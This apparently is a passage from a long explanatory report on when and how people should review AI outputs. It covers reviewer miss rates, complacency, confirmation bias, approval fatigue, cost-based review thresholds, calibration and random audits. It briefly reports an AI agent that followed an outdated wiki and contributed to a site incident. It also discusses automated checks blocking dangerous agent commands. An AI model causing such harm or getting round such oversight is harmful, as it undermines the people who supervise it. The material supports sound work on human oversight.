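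People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better performers (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. When the same researchers used the same screen for identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

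These results measure final accuracy, not catch rates. Final accuracy depends on both how many AI errors people correct and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones, so very different reviewers can reach the same total. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI gets 73 right and 27 wrong. Each of the three reviewers below would lower the number right to 69.

| Wrong answers corrected (of 27) | Right answers spoiled (of 73) | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
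|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 69% |
| 9 | 13 | 33% | 69% |
| 18 | 22 | 67% | 69% |

Accuracy figures sometimes imply a minimum catch rate. To raise accuracy on the bird images from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, a catch rate of at least 63%.

The same arithmetic explains why review can easily make a good AI worse. With the error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the false-correction rate *f*, a person improves a choice between two options only if:

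*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a model sorts 100 emails between two teams and gets 90 right. A worker who catches 40% of the ten errors fixes four emails. If she also wrongly moves 5% of the 90 correct ones, she misroutes four or five. About as many emails end up with the wrong team as before her review, even though she catches errors at a higher rate than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

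Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but mistakes on approval requests are rarely equally serious. A developer who refuses a safe command loses a minute, while one who approves a destructive command may lose a week's work. A reviewer could lower overall accuracy and still be worth having if she reliably stopped the few irreversible actions.

The positive result in creation tasks is encouraging for drafts, but it isn't direct evidence about errors. People who write with an AI may produce better texts because the model fills in routine passages and they supply the judgement, yet those texts can still contain mistakes that nobody noticed.

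Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were older tools that sorted or predicted things rather than generating text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. It found a similar pattern, with human-AI pairs doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Pairs did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, though the experiments that did this may have differed in other ways too.

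AI agents did nearly all of the work on the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step themselves, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied figures wrongly. The update is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that measured how well the AI did alone. The other results can show whether people do better with AI than without it, but not whether people working with AI do better than the AI alone.

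## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Extra time won't help a reviewer who no longer expects to find a mistake, and a reminder to stay alert won't help one who can't see the customer's contract.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss things more often when they seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If a company switches to a better model and the share of wrong drafts falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, customers get better answers overall, but the worker checking the drafts may be more likely to miss each remaining error.

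In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools hidden among overlapping photographs. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Specialists have the same problem. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* discusses a mammography study in which they missed 30% of the cancers when the images came up in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images showed one. The researchers add that people have little voluntary control over this, so telling a support worker that errors matter probably won't help much.

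*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. On average, people distinguished targets from non-targets about as well as when targets were common, but they required more evidence before reporting one.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. With *c* as the catch rate and *f* as the false-correction rate:

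sensitivity = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

criterion = −½ × [z(*c*) + z(*f*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a higher criterion needs more evidence before she objects. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are wrong.

| Criterion | Catch rate | Wrong drafts caught (of 10) | Right drafts wrongly changed (of 990) |
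|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 8 | 157 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 23 |

She is equally good at telling wrong drafts from good ones in both rows. With the higher criterion, she lets through three more wrong drafts but needlessly changes 134 fewer good ones. That is sensible unless a missed error does about 40 times as much harm as a needless change, so a reviewer who objects less often when errors are rare isn't necessarily lazy. But if a missed error means a cancelled insurance policy and a needless change means a reworded greeting, her criterion is far too high.

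The experiments used pictures, and reading a reply is a different task. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in smaller studies, which may mean that journals published mainly the striking results. The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming how rare the targets were. Support workers seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened a category as real examples became scarce. A worker who hasn't seen a wrong draft for weeks could therefore miss the next one or start "correcting" drafts that are fine.

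#### Planting errors on purpose

To help screeners catch threats, airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the system notifies her immediately. Airports use the system to train and monitor staff, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

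Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into every 250 real ones and gave the students feedback on the extra displays. The students found more of the real Ts, with almost no false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68% to about 76%.

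The gain didn't spread to other kinds of target. Students who searched for both Ts and Os got no better at finding one letter when the researchers planted only the other. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't inspect more of the display, which suggests why the gain was limited. If a company plants only wrong refund periods, its workers may therefore become good at spotting those but still overlook a missing warning about deleted photos.

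The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in about 200 million searches by players of Airport Scanner, a phone game. Players gave the least attention to the items that appeared least often. The planted errors should therefore include the rare and dangerous kinds, even if real ones appear only twice a year.

The first experiment also used many planted displays. There was one for every five real ones, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A team that reviews 1,000 drafts a day would need 200 planted drafts to match that ratio, which few managers would pay for. A smaller number of planted drafts would still measure the catch rate, but the company can't count on it to make workers much more watchful.

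Seeded errors work well for drafts, as long as the software stops planted drafts from reaching customers and then tells workers what they missed. They are harder to use for labels, because a false label on a real email could send a customer to the wrong queue. A company would have to use invented emails instead, and it would still learn nothing about the labels that nobody looks at.

#### Remedies that sound better than they are

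According to Becker and colleagues, showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't yet looked at didn't help, and making them wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Letting reviewers take back an answer looks more promising. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they are allowed to. When few displays contain a target, people get used to pressing "no" and sometimes press it before they finish looking. An "Undo" button that works for 30 seconds after "Send" might help people correct drafts in the same way, but it can't help a worker who never noticed the error. For labels, it would work only if routing were also delayed and someone was watching the labels.

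### Attention falls when a system usually works

People also watch a system less closely once they learn that it is usually right. Researchers call this complacency. Unlike with the low-prevalence effect, the reviewer may hardly look at all. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

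The best-known experiment in that review had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while software monitored the engine gauges. Those whose software performed at a steady level noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose software switched between good and bad spells. When watching the gauges was their only job, people did it well. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing work, such as a support worker has when she checks drafts while handling three live chats.

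The usual remedy is to limit how much a person reviews and for how long. The test of dangerous commands in Claude Code gives some support for this, since testers refused fewer of them late in a session, but it was not a trial of shorter sessions. Limiting reviews also requires reducing the number of requests that need approval. If a worker gets 200 approval requests a day and 150 of them only look up where a parcel is, letting the lookups run without her approval leaves 50 that deserve attention. Telling her to review 50 while the other 150 stay in the queue only postpones the work.

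Workload limits suit the review of drafts and approval requests, which reach reviewers even when they are tired. Such limits do little for automatic labels, where the more common problem is that nobody reviews them, but they make sense for staff who audit labels in batches.

Long reliance on AI may also weaken the knowledge that reviewers need. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper warns that call centres are handing junior work to AI agents, so staff don't learn the processes they will need when a difficult case reaches them. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it is plausible. A company could have each worker answer a few emails a week without an AI draft, which would keep workers in practice and provide independent replies to compare with the model's.

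### Seeing the answer first

A worker who reads the model's answer, "the second charge is a temporary hold," before thinking about the problem will probably start by looking for signs of a temporary hold. One remedy is to have her commit to her own answer before she sees the model's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose ingredients to swap so that a meal would contain fewer carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The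 designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who may not be the reviewers a manager is most worried about.

Newer evidence on judging first is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which everyone gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's answer. People still moved towards its wrong answers. This shows that judging first isn't much protection on questions people know little about. It doesn't show that judging first is useless, because neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first for comparison.

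#### The two confirmation-bias studies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports what you already think. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of help let people check an AI that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After guessing, participants chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Some also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model worked well.

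Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the chat. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's direct answers.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. This rough catch rate is generous. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat and did not later contradict itself. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its responses. On the questions the model had got right, participants ended up wrong about 18% of the time, and these losses outweighed the gains on the questions it had got wrong.

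Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. It did help on the questions where the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so someone should replicate the result before a company builds a product around it. The bonus made no detectable difference.

In the second study, which gave people much better conditions, 106 paid freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half the freelancers also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written.

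| Form of help | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers | No significant gain overall; better where the model was wrong |
| £6 bonus for good questioning | No detectable effect |
| AI-written research questions | No gain (73% with them, 74% without) |

The first group of freelancers did slightly worse with the research questions than without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so people may have wasted time on them that they could have spent better on their own ideas.

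Doing the research raised people's confidence in right answers, but it also raised their confidence in wrong ones, even in the later group, who earned $15 for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion look safer. For example, a worker who confirms that a draft gives the correct customer name, plan and payment date has learned very little about whether it states the refund rule correctly.

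Another ten people did the research without an AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, with roughly 90% and 88%, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a company might learn more by identifying its best reviewers than by redesigning the screen for everyone.

For drafts, the worker could judge first by writing one line about what the customer needs before seeing the model's reply. This takes perhaps ten seconds and might catch the missing Friday deadline. For labels, judging first means classifying the email without seeing the model's label. This gives an independent second opinion but saves no work, so it belongs in audits, not the daily queue. Showing the case for a different answer suits approval requests and contested labels, where there are few alternatives to argue for.

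### Checking takes effort and fluent text hides gaps

Checking a draft takes more effort than accepting it, and when a draft is well written, reviewers can't tell from the prose where to look for errors. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an attempt by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture to show people which parts are worth checking.

The experiment involved 140 Accenture research professionals, who each wrote two summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT's output. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple highlighting marked text that matched the prompt or other sources, orange marked statements that might be untrue, and blue listed information from the prompt that the output had left out. One group saw all three colours, one saw only orange and blue, and one saw plain text.

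McLaughlin reports in *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* that people without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. These percentages are relative, so if people with highlighting missed 20 errors out of 100, 31% more would be about 26. The difference was much larger for omissions.

| What people saw | Omissions found | Time taken |
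|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | Baseline |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant increase |
| All three colours | 48% | Longer |

The purple highlighting seems to have slowed reviewers down without helping them find more omissions. That makes sense, since it marked the text that needed the least attention.

The result is good news because there are few other remedies for omissions. But the tool could list only what was in the prompt and missing from the output. In the double-charge email, it could flag that the draft never mentions Friday, but not that it lacks a warning about deleted photos, unless the customer or the company's instructions had mentioned photos.

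*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) calls the tool hypothetical, so a working version might flag the wrong sentences or miss the important ones. Reviewers could then assume that someone had checked the unmarked sentences. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture sells advice on using AI.

All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the highlighting showed people where the problems were without teaching them anything. If so, their answers were accurate, and they would start missing omissions again once the highlighting was removed.

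Highlighting is more useful in drafts than on labels, because a label is one word and colouring it orange only repeats that the model's confidence is low. The nearest equivalent for labels would be to highlight the sentence in the email that fits the label least, such as "my rent is due on Friday" in an email marked "low" priority, but this would need testing.

### When someone else has already checked

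If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, together they catch 84%. The gain from a second reviewer may be smaller in practice, because people may put in less effort when they know that another person or a machine shares the job. Psychologists call this social loafing.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards, and they could see what it had marked. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found about 4.2 of these on average, while people working after the robot found about 3.3.

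The researchers blurred the images except where participants moved the mouse, which showed where each person looked. Both groups looked at about the same amount of each board and took about the same time. Those with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A manager who tracks reading time therefore can't tell from a normal time whether the reviewer thought about the case.

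The experiment was small, and the robot had been reliable until then, so complacency could explain part of the gap. The practical advice is much the same either way. A second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's findings until she has finished, and a worker shouldn't see "passed automatic check" above a draft unless she knows exactly what the check covered. A label such as "Refund period matches policy" is better than "Verified" because she can see which check she can skip and is less tempted to skip them all.

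Naming one responsible person may help too. In TechTarget's article, the adviser Dan Leiva argues that this person also needs the authority to stop a decision without being penalised for it. Naming someone could matter more for labels than for drafts, because a draft is already tied to the worker who sends it, while a label usually isn't tied to anyone. Someone responsible for the priority field, for example, has a reason to check whether anyone is reviewing the spam queue.

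### Replacing approvals with limits and automatic checks

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, doubts that any of this is worth doing for repeated approvals. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports his interview with The Register, in which he said that people asked to approve an AI agent's actions again and again start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

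Brandwine compares them with staff in an emergency room full of beeping machines. A new nurse runs to every alarm. After enough false alarms she stops running, nothing bad happens, and ignoring alarms becomes normal until a patient dies. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule because they have got away with it so far.

His alternative has several parts:

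- narrow permissions, so that an AI agent can't do most harmful things in the first place
- automatic checks on what it does within those permissions
- a separate identity for each AI agent, so that logs show what it did and on whose behalf
- a person who answers for the result, even if she approved none of the steps.

In the support system, the refund software could refuse any payment that exceeds the original charge, goes to a different card or repeats an earlier refund. The £48 refund would then go through on Wednesday without waiting for a worker, and the customer could pay her rent. Unlike a person's checks, these limits work as well on the two-hundredth request as on the first. Anthropic's automated check also blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, though the test was Anthropic's own.

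Fixed limits catch only what somebody thought of in advance. A rule that allows refunds of up to £50 would let through 200 mistaken refunds of £48, worth £9,600 in total, unless there is also a limit on the daily total. Amazon also has an interest in the conclusion. Hembree points out that it sells AI agents to businesses, which can run many more of them if no person has to approve each step, but he adds that this doesn't make Brandwine wrong. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM take similar positions, but they sell AI to businesses too, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

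#### What a person still adds

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a single week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one of them directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company then added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

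Both sides can cite this case. A person was already in the loop and followed the wrong advice. But a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, which an automatic check that relied on the same wiki would not have detected. She also reviews a limited number of changes in a system she knows, unlike the reviewers Brandwine criticises, who click through one request after another.

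Some evidence supports the argument that people supply context. Recchia and colleagues revisited an earlier experiment in which people and an AI did better together than either did alone, and concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. They expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more facts. It should last longer for facts that aren't written down. For example, a worker may remember that the customer phoned last week to add a second subscription for her daughter, which would explain the "double" charge. A limit on the refund software would not reveal this.

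Accountability is a weaker reason to keep approvals. Brandwine says that if his AI agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is still responsible, whether or not he clicked "Allow". That seems right, and the lawyers who signed filings with invented cases show that people can sign work without checking it. But someone who has to answer for an AI agent's work also needs the power to change its limits or switch it off. If a support worker is blamed for refunds but can't change the rules for them, all she can do is take the complaints.

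Limits and automatic checks therefore work best for approval requests and for labels that lead to an action, because these are frequent, narrow and easy to express as rules. In drafts, automatic checks can verify amounts, dates and links, and would have caught the 30-day promise. They can't reliably determine whether a reply answers what the customer meant to ask, but a worker who no longer has to check dates has more time to judge that.

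## Working out which outputs need a person

Limits and automatic checks reduce the number of outputs that people have to review. Somebody still has to decide which ones need review, and comparing costs is a reasonable way to start.

### When a review pays for itself

A review prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. If *e* is the error rate, *d* is the catch rate (*c* in the earlier formulas), and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, each review prevents a loss of *e* × *d* × *L* on average.

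Against this stand the cost of one review, *r*, and the cost of each false correction, *M*. Review therefore pays if:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*

Suppose a company's model writes 10,000 drafts a month, and 5% are wrong. Workers catch 30% of the errors, about the share that physicians caught in AI-written replies to patients. An error costs $40, a review costs $0.50 in staff time, and workers never make a good draft worse.

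| What workers review | Errors stopped | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts, 5% wrong | 150 of 500 | $6,000 | $5,000 | +$1,000 |
| All drafts, 2% wrong | 60 of 200 | $2,400 | $5,000 | −$2,600 |
| The 2,000 least confident, 5% wrong | 90 of 500 | $3,600 | $1,000 | +$2,600 |

Review breaks even when about 4.2% of drafts are wrong ($0.50 divided by 0.3 × $40). If a better model brings the error rate down to 2%, reviewing every draft costs more than it saves. Without review, customers would then get 200 wrong replies a month, fewer than the 350 that used to get past the reviewers.

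The third row assumes that the 2,000 drafts with the lowest confidence scores contain 60% of the errors. In that group 15% of drafts are wrong, far above the break-even rate, compared with 2.5% of the other 8,000. This option is the most profitable, but it lets 410 errors reach customers, compared with 350 if every draft is reviewed. If the company has underestimated the harm and an error costs more than about $67, it should review everything.

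False corrections can quickly use up the gain. If workers spoil 1% of the 9,500 good drafts and each mistake costs $10, the $1,000 gain in the first row falls to $50.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives almost the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should check a value if *q* < 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that the value is right and *h* is the probability that it is wrong after review. Because *h* covers both the errors the reviewer misses and those she introduces, the two conditions are the same if a false correction causes the same loss as a missed error. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of reviewers.

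A simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that review can lower accuracy if the reviewer makes too many mistakes. An environmental AI system was right 92.7% of the time without review. When it passed its doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rose to 93.6%. With a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%.

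A company can time its reviews to find *r* and plant known errors to estimate *d*. Lonkar recommends recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct value or passed on a case she couldn't settle. The loss *L* is usually the hardest to estimate.

### Chow's rule

Selective review means sending only some outputs to a person. The classic rule for choosing them comes from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which are the starting point for *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025). Under Chow's rule, a classifier hands over a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold, and the threshold depends on the penalty assigned to handing over a case.

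*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which handing an item to a person counts as a fifth as bad as making an error. The classifier should then keep only the labels that are more than 80% likely to be right. The decision is the same whether a label's probability is 88% or 96%.

The rule is a special case of the cost condition. If the reviewer catches every error and never changes a correct label, the condition becomes *e* > *r*/*L*. For a single email, *e* is the probability that the label is wrong.

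Suppose a wrong topic label costs $5 in delay and rerouting, and a check costs $0.50. A person should then check any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An email labelled "billing" with 97% probability has an expected loss of $0.15, so it can go straight to the billing team. An email labelled "login" with 72% probability has an expected loss of $1.40, so it's worth checking.

If the reviewer catches only 60% of wrong labels, the threshold drops from 90% to about 83%. A weaker reviewer should see fewer emails because each of her reviews prevents less harm but costs the same.

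Real costs can make the threshold for review surprisingly high. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides when a person should check a model's judgement of online content. The paper puts the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. At that ratio, a review is worth its cost only if the model's label is more than 64% likely to be wrong, even if the reviewer is always right.

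### Whether the confidence score means anything

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the labels a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models gave their answers 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of one task, guessing someone's age at death to within a year, they gave 34% confidence to answers that had about a 10% chance of being right.

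That pattern is a problem for selective review, because confidence is most inflated on the cases that most need a person. Newer models may well do better. On the age-at-death questions, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were already much better calibrated than the others.

More information can also raise a model's confidence without making that confidence better justified. When language models rated scientific papers from the abstract alone in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), their confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. With the full text, it clustered between 0.7 and 1.0, but the models still badly overrated some papers.

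A company can correct its model's confidence scores by measuring how often the labels are right. It could group last month's labels by confidence score, have someone check 200 from each group, and use each group's measured accuracy in place of the scores. If labels with a score of 90% turn out to be right 81% of the time, the routing rule should treat them as 81% likely to be right.

The correction may differ by label. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In a support system, "spam" might need a score of 99% while "billing" needs 85%.

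Calibration alone isn't enough. If a model gives every email 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use its scores to choose which emails to check. The scores also have to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier whose confidence scores work fairly well for identifying which outputs need a person. It sorts reviews of scientific papers into those written by a person, polished by a model, or generated by a model. Its confidence averages 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it can label 79% of reviews automatically, and 94.7% of those labels are correct.

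Other scores are less useful. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports a test in which a model worked out the successive treatments of 136 patients from their records. Clinicians who checked patients in random order had to review 82% of them before the overall error rate fell to 5%. Starting with the model's least confident answers reduced that share to 62%, and a method that also used the evidence in the records reduced it to 46%.

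The 62% of cases with the lowest confidence held about 82% of the errors, whereas a random 62% would hold 62% of them on average. Reviewing the low-confidence cases first therefore saves work, but much less than in the invented example, where 20% of drafts held 60% of the errors. A company should measure what share of the errors its low-confidence cases hold before it relies on the third row of the table.

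### The confident error

Selective review can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the peer-review classifier labels 1,000 reviews, about 790 score above the threshold, and about 42 of those labels are wrong. Nobody checks these labels, so some honest reviewers may be wrongly flagged as having used AI.

Reviewers see only the low-confidence labels, so their corrections won't reveal errors in the high-confidence ones. A manager could therefore assume that high-confidence labels are always right.

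Some confident errors come from cases unlike anything the model learned from. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which fit two labels about equally, from novel ones, which resemble little in the training data. An email that reads "you charged me after I cancelled" is ambiguous between "billing" and "cancellation", so its confidence score will probably be low. The Greek email that ended up in the spam queue may have been novel to the model, even though the model gave it a high score.

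Conformal prediction compares each new case with past examples and keeps every label that fits well enough. If two labels remain, the case is ambiguous, and if none remain, it is novel. Software can act when exactly one label remains and send all other cases to a person. The method guarantees that the remaining labels include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

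The guarantee is weaker for the labels that software acts on. Suppose there are only two labels, and neither can be ruled out for 40% of emails. Those emails can't count as errors, so all the errors, which make up 5% of emails, are among the other 60%, where about 8% of labels are wrong.

Probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, can find some of the errors the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on answers to financial questions. For two of the three models tested, the 20% of answers a probe selected for human review included 7.5 to 12 percentage points more of the errors than the 20% selected using the probability the model gave to its own answer. For the third, whose ordinary outputs were already informative, the probe did no better than a combination of those outputs. Most companies that rent a model can't use probes, because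 they can't read its internal activity.

### Random checks and the rule of three

The remedy is to check some high-confidence outputs at random. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which people check every output below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold is then adjusted based on the results.

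Suppose a company is willing to let 10% of the model's errors escape review, and it spot-checks 5% of the confident outputs. For every error found in a spot check, about 19 others went unchecked, so the method raises the threshold by 17 steps. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. Over time, these changes balance when about 10% of errors go unchecked. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the company then has to review far more outputs.

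In tests on data labelling and on screening for unsafe AI replies, the share of errors left unreviewed was generally close to the target. But Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right. When the method meets a 10% target, reviewers check outputs containing 90% of the errors. If they catch 30% of those, they stop 27% of all errors and the other 73% get through.

Random checks mainly measure how common errors are. A 5% sample can catch at most about one in 20 high-confidence errors, but it can show that a group of outputs needs attention.

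#### If the sample contains no errors

Suppose a worker carefully checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the error rate after *n* cases with no errors is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons who reported no complications use the rule when they had more than 30 cases. One error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Lonkar calculates that a company would need 2,995 cases in a row without an error to show that its error rate is below 0.1%.

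The limit applies only to the group the sample represents. If three of the 300 emails were in Greek, the company has learned almost nothing about Greek emails, because three correct labels are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. It should draw a separate sample for any small group in which an error would be serious.

The cases must also be independent. As Lonkar notes, invoices that share a supplier's template aren't separate tests, and the same goes for 300 emails about one outage. The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. If she catches only 60% of them, a clean sample of 300 puts the true error rate below about 1.7%, not 1%.

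A company that works out limits for several labels shouldn't add them up. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism, so the total would overstate the risk.

### What the cost condition leaves out

#### Reversibility

The loss *L* is an average, so it can be low even when one error is very expensive. If 499 errors cost $10 each and one costs $15,000, the average is about $40. A worker who catches 30% of errors has a 70% chance of missing the $15,000 one.

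An error does less harm if someone can undo it and notices it in time. A billing email in the wrong queue is delayed by an hour if the team there passes it on, while a deleted account may be impossible to recover. Lonkar sets a separate limit for each kind of critical error, so a good overall score can't make up for exceeding one. A support company could similarly require a person to review every deletion, however high the model's confidence score.

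#### Delay

A review that takes a worker 30 seconds may keep the customer waiting three hours. In the invented example, reviewing all 10,000 drafts gains $1,000, or 10 cents per draft. If the wait does more than 10 cents of harm to the average customer, that gain disappears.

#### Who bears the loss

Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when dissatisfied customers left. That estimate is useful for a company's budget, but it leaves out the harm a hateful post does to the person it attacks. It also leaves out the £35 bank charge a customer incurs because of a late refund and never mentions. A company that counts only its own losses will do the least review where the people harmed by its errors are least likely to complain.

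#### Errors with a shared cause

The condition treats every error as a separate event, but one outdated help page could put the same wrong refund rule into 200 drafts. If workers catch 30% of these and fix only the draft in front of them, 140 customers get the wrong rule. If the first worker to notice the error has the page corrected immediately, an average of two or three wrong replies will already have gone out. But if every worker learned the rule from that page, they will catch none of these errors.

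These are reasons not to rank outputs only by their chance of being wrong. The title of *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes that risk from the value of a review. If a draft about opening hours had a 20% chance of a $2 error, and workers caught 90% of such errors, a review would save 36 cents on average. A review would save $2.40 on average for a draft about cancelling an insurance policy with a 4% chance of a $200 error, even if workers caught only 30% of such errors.

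### A trial in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested selective review much more rigorously than businesses usually do. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

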